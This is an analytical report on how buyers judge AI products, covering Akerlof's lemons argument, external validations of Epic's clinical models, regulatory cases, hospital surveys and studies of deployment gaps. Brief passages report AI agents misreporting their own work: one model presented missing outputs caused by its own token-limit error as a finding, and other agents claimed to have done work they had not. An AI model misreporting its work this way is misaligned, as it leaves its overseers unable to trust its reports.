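A superintendent who wants to test a product on easy and hard tasks needs the vendor's permission and someone who can mark the answers. Otherwise, the superintendent has to rely on the vendor's claims. Economists have studied markets like this since 1970, when George Akerlof explained why buyers who can't tell a sound used car from a "lemon" may end up with mostly lemons to choose from.

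### The market for lemons, premise by premise

The argument is based on a market in which sellers know how good their products are but buyers can't tell before they pay. Sellers of bad products in this market can charge the same price and make the same claims as sellers of good ones. Buyers know all this, so they offer only what a product of average quality is worth.

Suppose a good note-writing tool is worth $100,000 a year to a hospital and costs its vendor $70,000 to supply, while a bad one is worth $20,000 and costs $10,000. If half the tools on sale are good, a hospital that can't tell them apart should pay no more than $60,000. Good vendors would lose money at that price, so they leave. Once hospitals realise that only bad tools remain, they offer at most $20,000. Good vendors can stay only if at least 62.5% of the tools on sale are good, which makes the average tool worth at least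 $70,000.

Good vendors could try to set themselves apart by publishing their results. In theory, if buyers can verify results and publishing is free, this should lead almost every vendor to publish. The best vendor publishes first, and buyers lower their opinion of those that haven't. The next best then publishes so that buyers don't assume it is as bad as the rest, and so on down to the worst. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Life Gives You AI* that this process often stops partway. Sellers publish flattering results, delay or bury the others, and make their products hard to compare. For example, an AI vendor can advertise a benchmark on which its system did well without disclosing which patients the system did badly on.

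A vendor that has tested its tool at three hospitals may not know how well it will work at a fourth. In that case, even an honest vendor can't tell the buyer what they need to know until someone tests the tool there.

The English hospital panels doubted they could tell tenders apart, which fits the premise that buyers can't judge quality. Free trials and repeat purchases weaken that premise. A clinic that pays by the month can leave after a bad month, so a vendor that wants renewals has a reason to be honest. But the vendor has this reason only if users notice errors. A doctor may spot a mistake in a note about a patient seen ten minutes ago, but a hospital may never learn that an alarm failed to sound.

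Outside inspection can help too. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which prominently displayed hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices and drew customers to the cleaner ones. Public report cards on health care also changed behaviour, but some providers became choosier about which patients they treated.

The assumption that buyers are wary may be the one least likely to hold for AI. If the hospitals in the example believed every vendor, they would pay up to $100,000 for any tool. Good and bad vendors would both stay in business, and a hospital that bought a bad tool could lose up to $80,000 a year. So trusting buyers tend to pay too much for bad products instead of missing good ones, as wary buyers tend to do.

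### An experiment with good and bad systems

Erlei and colleagues tested how people behave in such a market, using 330 online volunteers rather than approvers. Each volunteer made ten decisions about whether a photographed patch of skin was cancerous, ten about whether to approve a loan, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer each question themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They then learned whether the answer was right, and earned 30 coins if it was.

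Good systems were right 90% of the time, and lemons were right 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, and the volunteers were not told how many. The systems were replaced with a new set after every decision, so volunteers could not find a good one and stick with it.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others also saw each system's accuracy in testing, but a third of the lemons had tested as well as the good systems. One group, whose systems included nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified every lemon.

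The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. The table shows how often a decision handed to an AI would be right, as calculated from the design.

| Lemons among the ten systems | Picking at random | Picking one that tested well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% |

A typical volunteer should have handed everything over to the AI when there were three lemons, and nothing when there were nine, unless they could see the data quality. When there were six, using the AI benefited only people who could see test accuracy.

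The volunteers handed over fewer decisions as lemons became more common, but the drop was far too small. Going by the counts in *When Life Gives You AI*, volunteers outside the fully informed group handed over about 60% of decisions when three systems were lemons, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. They overestimated the number of lemons when lemons were rare and underestimated it when they were common. Feedback after every decision did little to correct this. An approver who buys once and never sees the individual errors has even less chance to learn.

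Seeing test accuracy did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. When three of the systems were lemons, people who saw it got about 1.2 more answers right per ten decisions. With six lemons, the gain was about 0.8, and with nine it was too small to distinguish from chance. This suggests that requiring vendors to disclose even one number could help buyers, although the labels in the experiment were truthful, free and all in the same form, and vendors' claims often are not.

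The 30 people in the fully informed group could always pick out the one system that was right 90% of the time, yet they handed over only about 58% of their decisions. That cost them 147 coins on average, or about five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but they did not test which mattered. They also tested full disclosure only when nine of the systems were bad, and seeing so many bad systems may have put people off the good one.

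The lemons in the experiment were extreme, whereas bad products on the market are usually closer in quality to good ones and harder to recognise. All three tasks had two possible answers, so a coin toss would be right half the time, and someone who knew that a system was right only 15% of the time could be right 85% of the time by choosing the opposite answer. Prices were fixed and no sellers took part, so the experiment tested only the buyers' half of Akerlof's argument.

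### Epic's sepsis model

The best-documented gap between a vendor's claim and outside measurements involves a model from Epic, the leading supplier of electronic health records to American hospitals. The model, released in 2018 and adopted by hundreds of hospitals, estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documentation. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

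University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). With the alarm set to go off at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, partly because sepsis occurred in just 7% of all stays.

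Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after clinicians had stepped in. Singh thought Epic's definition had little clinical meaning, though he did not consider its analysis wrong.

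Epic disputed the study in a statement reported by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had picked a low alarm threshold and left out the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, though the researchers stayed within Epic's recommended range. It doesn't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Flagging the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model flagged about 38 stays for each of them. A hospital can't tell from an AUROC whether that is worthwhile, because it depends on how long it takes to check a patient.

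A single disputed model is weak evidence about a vendor's claims in general. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. The table compares AUROCs for the five models with more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Outside studies combined | Lowest and highest result |
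|---|---|---|---|
| Patient getting worse | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death (end-of-life care) | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's figures were higher in every row, but its figure in the first row was almost exactly right. An approver who had learned from the sepsis case to subtract 0.15 from every figure Epic claimed would have badly underrated the model that detects when patients are getting worse. The last column matters more to a particular hospital because it shows how much results varied from place to place. Some of the lowest results came from unusual groups, such as patients on long courses of antibiotics at home.

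Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, and this time a study supported its performance claim. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems and reported AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic had claimed 0.83 to 0.86. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs without tuning.

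Even an accurate claim left out a lot that a hospital needs to know. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The AUROC excludes the 30% of Michigan sepsis patients this affected.

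### Workado and Pieces

Workado advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company in April 2025. According to the FTC's official notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado had no good evidence for that figure. The FTC alleged that the model had been trained to classify only academic writing, although customers were submitting marketing copy, and that it was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

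Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. In the final order, which the commissioners approved 3–0, the FTC barred the company from making claims about such products without competent and reliable evidence. It also made Workado keep that evidence and email its customers about the settlement.

A buyer could have caught this problem in minutes by generating 20 advertisements with AI and running them through the detector. A detector that was 98% accurate on such text would flag 19 or 20 of them, and one that was 53% accurate would flag about 11.

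Pieces Technologies made a claim that was much harder to check, advertising a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 for software that summarises patients' charts and drafts clinical notes. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement, saying an investigation had found the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, Healthcare Dive reported, and it paid no penalty.

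The attorney general gave no error rate of his own, so the case documents a dispute over the claimed rate but does not measure any gap between the claimed and actual rates. A hospital probably could not have settled the dispute itself. By the rule of three, it would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to support a rate of 1 in 100,000. If checking each output against the patient's record took five minutes, this would take 25,000 hours. The hospital would also have to know which errors Pieces counted as severe.

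The settlement requires Pieces either to explain what its accuracy figures mean and how it calculates them, or to have an independent auditor substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the product.

Regulators picked these two companies because something looked wrong, so the cases can't show how often AI vendors exaggerate. Patel and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it covers every Epic model with published outside tests, but Epic is only one vendor.

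### What organisations check

A January 2025 study in *Health Affairs* found that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias, according to Healthcare Dive. Hospitals were more likely to test if they had healthier finances, belonged to larger groups or had built their own models.

Figures for 2024 from ONC, the federal health-technology office, look much better. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 82% had evaluated accuracy, 71% for all or most of their models and 11% for only some or a few. Another 15% said they didn't know. The person answering was usually the hospital's chief information officer, so in some hospitals a senior technology official could not say whether anyone had checked the models.

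These surveys come closer to real approvers than almost any experiment does, but they rely on hospitals' own accounts, and about half of hospitals did not respond. The question about accuracy doesn't show whether hospitals got the results before or after deciding to buy. A hospital could also count either a thorough study or a quick look at a vendor's dashboard as an evaluation.

The figures also cover only predictive models, and hospitals have since moved quickly to generative AI. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations. Testing a note-writer takes more work than testing a sepsis alarm, because somebody has to read the notes instead of computing accuracy by comparing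 risk scores with later diagnoses.

Public agencies often have less information, since more than half of the vendor information sheets that Kuehnert and colleagues read gave no performance results. In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, unless the agency's chief AI officer waives the requirement. An agency that can't inspect a vendor's code or data must test the system in another way, such as by querying it directly or by giving the vendor test cases and collecting the results. The second method is weaker, because the agency has to trust that the vendor's staff didn't help the system. In a companion memorandum on purchasing, the office asks agencies to write continued monitoring into their contracts.

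### Approvers who may not be fooled

The buyers discussed so far wanted the best system but lacked the information to find it. Other approvers may know that a claim is poorly supported and approve the product anyway because approval benefits them.

Hospital executives may buy sepsis alarms partly to avoid blame. Federal health agencies judge American hospitals on their sepsis rates, and international guidelines strongly recommend screening for the condition. An executive who turns down an alarm that hundreds of other hospitals use may have to answer alone for the next missed case, while one who buys it can point to those hospitals. Blame can also spread within a hospital. ONC found that in 74% of hospitals more than one group was accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and in a quarter of them four groups were. Several groups may catch more problems than one would, but each can assume that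 another has done the checking.

Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study was published, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model. This is the most suggestive evidence that lack of information was not the whole problem, since otherwise more of them should have dropped the model by then.

There are more innocent explanations. Epic recommends tuning the second version on at least 35,000 patient visits, which is a lot of work for a small hospital. The first version also did well in some places, and its AUROCs in Wong and colleagues' comparison ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Some of the people responsible may never have heard of the study.

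*Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, from the Association of Health Care Journalists, lists the *Health Affairs* researchers' suggested reasons that hospitals skip local testing. Testing may cost too much, the hospital may lack staff with the skills, or it may gain nothing financially from testing. Hospitals may also make mistakes, such as underestimating the harm a bad model could do. The hospitals did not give these reasons themselves, but the finding that richer hospitals test more fits the explanation about cost.

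The rapid adoption of generative AI is just as ambiguous. In 2024, 32% of hospitals had it and another 25% planned to adopt it within a year, which would have brought the total to 57%, but 77% had it in 2025. Hospitals may have copied each other to avoid looking backward. They may also have seen that note-writing tools saved doctors time. Convenience probably matters too, since Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using Epic's records were about 20 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than similar hospitals with other suppliers.

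The evidence for incentives is therefore circumstantial, and none of these surveys measured prestige or fear of blame. The evidence that people misjudge AI systems is more direct, but most of it comes from volunteers with no career at stake. A study could separate the two explanations by asking executives, in confidence, how well they expect a product to perform before they sign, and then measuring its actual performance. Executives who expected 95% and got 70% would have been misled, while those who expected 70% would have had other reasons for signing.

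Which remedies would work depends on whether the executive approving a product has been misled or already knows it is mediocre. A clearer report could help a misled executive. Evidence for this comes from Brazilian officials, who changed their beliefs after seeing research results. A clearer report would do little for an executive who already knows the product is mediocre, but that person might respond to a rule requiring a local test, or to having to sign a statement of what the test found.

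### Evaluators inside the AI companies

Buyers who can't check a claim can sometimes rely on someone who can. In late 2026, the makers of the most advanced models began giving outsiders internal access. That October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to its own employees' and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

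OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements make it harder for a developer to publish only its good news. But developers still choose whom to admit, and readers can't judge how much a redaction matters without seeing what it covers. A delayed report could also appear after customers have signed their contracts.

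Even a full and prompt report on a developer's model would give a hospital only part of the information it needs. The hospital usually buys a product that another company has built on the model, with its own instructions and connections to patient records. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI don't test how that product performs with the hospital's patients.

Patel and colleagues recommend running a predictive model silently first. The model scores real patients, but staff don't see the scores, and the hospital later compares them with the patients' outcomes. If 5% of patients develop sepsis, a silent run covering 2,000 admissions would include about 100 cases, enough to distinguish an alarm that catches a third of them from one that catches two-thirds.

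## Why performance falls between the test and the workplace

The *deployment gap* is the difference between a system's performance in a demonstration or test and its performance in real use. A system that gets 90% of test cases right and 70% of real ones has a gap of 20 percentage points. A gap can open even if the vendor reported the 90% honestly and the software hasn't changed, because the cases, the users or the standard for acceptable work are different. A hospital can use a silent run, in which staff don't see the model's predictions, to measure how well the model predicts outcomes for its own patients, but not what happens once staff act on the predictions.

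### A different mix of cases

Suppose a system for answering parents' emails gets 95% of simple emails right and 55% of complicated ones. The vendor tests it on a set in which 90% of the emails are simple, and truthfully reports an accuracy of 91%. In a school district where only 60% of emails are simple, the same system will have an accuracy of 79%. The district could calculate this before buying if the vendor published separate figures for simple and complicated emails, but the average alone isn't enough.

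This correction works only for the kinds of cases that were in the test. Waymo's crash record on city streets, for example, contained no sign that its cars would drive into a construction closure on a freeway.

### When the public uses the chatbot

A system can also do worse because of what its users tell it and what they do with its answers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

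The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through an online platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot, and the fourth could use anything they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The participants were members of the public rather than approvers, but they are the people who would use such a tool if a health service provided it. The study ran from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old.

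| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants did much worse than the models they were using. With any of the chatbots, at most 34.5% of their final answers included a relevant condition, and at most 44.2% gave the right course of action. People without a chatbot gave the right course of action about as often, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies they named one about 45% of the time.

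On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but 69% of the time when a participant described the symptoms. Participants then left at least half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models made mistakes too. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Participants also had trouble choosing between suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, which is only slightly more accurate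 than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

A health service could not have predicted these results from the usual tests. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models usually reached the 60% pass mark. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers also had a second AI play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from real people.

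The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had less reason to keep questioning the chatbot than someone with a frightening headache would. A newer chatbot might also ask better questions, which would help when users leave out symptoms. Better questions might help less with the larger loss, which came after the right answer was on the screen. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better.

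A later study of a different kind of product, *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (Shome, Krishnan and Das, 2026), had a more encouraging result. In it, 31 people who often used chatbots but were new to agents tried two commercial AI agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Most managed the tasks, which the researchers had kept simple, but participants still struggled when an agent could not do what they expected or sent them too many messages. Nobody did the tasks without an agent, so the study can't show whether the agents helped.

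### Context that nobody wrote down

An exam question includes the information needed to answer it, but a request at work often doesn't. A school clerk replying to a parent may know that the family complained last month and that the head teacher likes to see any correspondence about transport. An AI system doesn't have this information unless someone provides it.

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong when people give an agent short, vague instructions. From 163,487 Reddit posts, they identified 23 ways agents fail, such as making changes nobody asked for or claiming to have done something they hadn't. The researchers left out cases in which the agent lacked the ability to do the work, so an agent could pass its developer's tests and still fail in any of these ways. Similarly, the maintainers in METR's study rejected some working code because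 it ignored the project's conventions. People post about unusual and annoying experiences, so the Reddit data can't show how common these failures are.

An organisation can close part of this gap by writing its rules down for the system, but it will probably miss the ones that staff follow without thinking.

### Twenty steps at 95% each

Real jobs also tend to be longer than test questions. If a job has 20 steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will finish the job without an error only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it will do so 82% of the time. To do so 95% of the time, it would need to get about 99.7% of steps right.

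This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. In practice, errors often cluster. A system might get every step right on 95% of jobs and every step wrong on the other 5%. It would still be right on 95% of steps, but would also finish 95% of jobs.

The calculation also assumes a single error ruins the job. A system that notices and repairs some of its errors will do much better, as the table shows.

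| Share of its errors the system repairs | Jobs finished at 95% per step | Jobs finished at 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 82% |
| Half | 60% | 90% |
| Four-fifths | 82% | 96% |

If the 95% system repairs four-fifths of its errors, the result is as good as if it had made only a fifth as many. But a system can repair only the errors it detects, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that GPT-6 Astra didn't repair. While running a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

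EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports results for much longer jobs. The benchmark tested 18 models on simulated nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the models completed fewer than 20%. If every hour were equally hard and errors were independent, a model that completed 20% of the days would get through any single hour about 84% of the time, so an approver who watched it for an hour would probably see nothing wrong.

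### Work that an employer would accept

A test may give credit for work that an employer would send back. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and judged the results as it would judge a person's. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it.

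The arithmetic for long tasks also applies to requirements, so a system that usually meets each requirement may still rarely meet them all. Some requirements are also harder than others. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that only 35% of the work is left for a person.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported a further round in November, in which none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. An approver who used the index to choose between them would have missed this difference.

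Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch AI would expect a contractor to. An organisation that would be happy with a contractor's analysis could therefore already use them for this work. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a reason not to rely on a model to check its own work.

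These results come from a few tasks at one research organisation, Epoch AI, which was judging possible replacements for its own staff. The choice of tasks also made the models look worse. Epoch AI had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks that models can do, the remaining ones will always make AI look unready.

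This part of the gap can shrink quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Scale AI, one of the index's makers, found that 45.6% of the failed projects were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with problems such as truncated videos and empty folders. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that turned down an AI agent for this kind of work in 2025 should test one again.

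### Failures too rare to show up in a trial

Suppose the email system sends a harmful reply to one in 10,000 emails. A trial of 500 emails has a 95% chance of containing no harmful replies, but a large district that sends 200,000 replies a year should expect about 20 harmful ones. The district can't determine the harmful-reply rate from a clean trial. By the rule of three, 500 emails without a harmful reply are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6%, or 1,200 harmful replies a year.

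Once the system is in use, these failures may be hard to spot. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate different kinds of failure, and those rated most severe were also rated hardest to notice. The users were judging described scenarios, so the study did not measure what people actually notice. Still, the ratings are a reason not to treat a lack of complaints as proof that nothing is going wrong. A district could instead have someone check a random sample of replies every month, which would gradually lower the highest plausible failure rate.

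### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Performance doesn't always fall in real use. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI in Swedish breast cancer screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) without AI. In the other, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them look for cancers.

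ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives promising interim figures of 44% less reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected. The full results had to show whether the AI group would have more *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

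| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers, a statistically significant increase, without raising more false alarms. The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, but the difference was not significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The researchers had set out to check that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly passed that test.

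Some coverage overstated the trial's result. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. A hospital executive who read only that article would expect a benefit the trial did not establish.

The trial also leaves open how much good the extra detection did. Applying the published rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 338 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without. But the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the 76 extra cancers probably would not otherwise have come to light within two years. Finding some of them early may have saved lives, while others might never have caused harm, and it will take longer to find out how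 many of each there were.

Several features of the trial make its results useful to another hospital. It took place within routine screening, so the women and radiologists were similar to those the hospital would have. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group was healthier to begin with. The trial compared AI with the standard practice it would replace, in which two radiologists read each scan. The researchers also waited for the interval cancers to appear, so they had a check that did not depend on the AI or on the radiologists' first opinion. By contrast, Epic had tested its first sepsis model against a definition of sepsis that relied partly on doctors' actions.

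A buyer elsewhere should still check how its own setting differs from the trial's. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the trial used version 1.7.0 of Transpara. A hospital buying now may get a later version. Where one radiologist normally reads each scan, AI can't save work by removing the second reader. The full results came out more than four years after the first women joined the trial, and few approvers can wait that long.

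### Why the screening result held and the chatbots' did not

An approver could not have predicted these outcomes from the scores. The chatbots named a relevant condition 95% of the time when tested without human users, while the radiologists with AI found 80.5% of cancers. The 80.5% is a better guide to real use because researchers measured it with real patients and the radiologists who made the decisions.

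The two systems also required very different things of their users. A mammogram gives the software a complete image in a standard form, and radiologists are trained to judge what the software flags. The chatbot's users had to decide, without medical training, which symptoms to mention and which suggestion to believe. Epoch AI's chart-making task was more like the mammograms, since staff could see at once whether a chart was good enough. These cases suggest that the gap is smaller when users have little to supply and can recognise a bad result. But the cases are few and differ in many other ways, so they can't show which difference mattered most.

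Evidence from real use also applies only to the job the system was doing. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore does not show that the software can safely clear mammograms no radiologist has seen, and a hospital that wanted to use it that way would need to test it first.

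## Whether trying the system corrects the first impression

An organisation that doubts a vendor's figures often runs a pilot. It gives some staff the tool for a few weeks or months, asks them what they think, and buys the tool if they like it. Unlike a benchmark, a pilot has real users doing real work. But a survey at the end measures only what users believe about the tool, and several studies have found such beliefs to be very inaccurate even after people had used a tool.

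### Same model, different description

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested whether using a chatbot erases the effect of what people heard about it beforehand. They recruited 162 American online workers, not approvers, and gave each person one of six models, three of OpenAI's GPT models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each person first saw a page with a model's name, its release year and ratings of its reasoning, speed and creativity. A third saw an accurate page, a third saw a page for a better model, and a third saw a page for a worse model. Some people using GPT-3.5 therefore believed they had GPT-5.

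Everyone then did three tasks with the model: recreating a picture, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny phrases to fit sets of letters. They rated the model before and after.

| Description people saw | Usefulness and ease of use, before (1–5) | Intelligence, before (1–7) | Ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the real model | 4.21 | 5.46 | Fell |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 | Fell slightly |
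| Worse than the real model | 3.96 | 4.79 | Rose |

Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close. The oversold group, which saw the flattering description, had weaker models on average, because the researchers could not oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst. If people had judged the models only on performance, this group should have ended up less impressed than the undersold one. However, the paper statistically tests only the ratings before use and the changes in them, not the gap that remained.

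GPT-5 graded the finished work. Scores rose with each step up in the actual model, while the model's description had no detectable effect on them. The description did affect how people worked. In the phrase-writing task, the oversold group submitted phrases about twice as close to the model's wording as the undersold group did.

Changes in people's ratings were related to whether they felt the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but not to the quality of their work. This is weaker evidence than it looks for Morabito and colleagues' conclusion that users are rating how the model was pitched to them, because someone who expects excellent work and gets it has no reason to change their rating. A fairer test would compare the quality of the work with people's final ratings. The quality scores were also noisy, since human graders agreed only weakly with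 GPT-5 and with each other, and noise can hide a real link.

The sample was small, with 54 people per description, and the researchers did not correct for running many tests. The initial difference in usefulness ratings (p = 0.029) would not be significant after correcting for even two tests, though the difference in perceived intelligence (p = 0.0009) would remain significant under a much stricter correction. The tasks were also creative, and whether a phrase is funny is more a matter of opinion than whether an invoice is correct. The study is reasonable evidence that the effect of a sales pitch can persist after one short session, but it provides little evidence about months of routine work.

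Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity, or measuring expectations, whenever an evaluation relies on users' judgments. Evaluators at McLeod Health, for example, ranked clinical notes without knowing which vendor had produced them.

### Developers who thought they were faster

Experts can misjudge a tool in their own field, too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which 16 programmers completed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and the researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. The table shows the results in minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

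| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers' experience in the trial moved their estimate by 4 minutes, towards a result that was 43 minutes away. They still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer, since their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6. The measured result came from times they had recorded themselves for each task. But they could not observe how long the same task would have taken the other way. Random assignment made it possible to estimate this by comparing averages.

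The slowdown finding is now out of date. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their large, complicated projects so well that AI could help them less. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR's February update (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. The ranges run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits, so both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR calls the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger.

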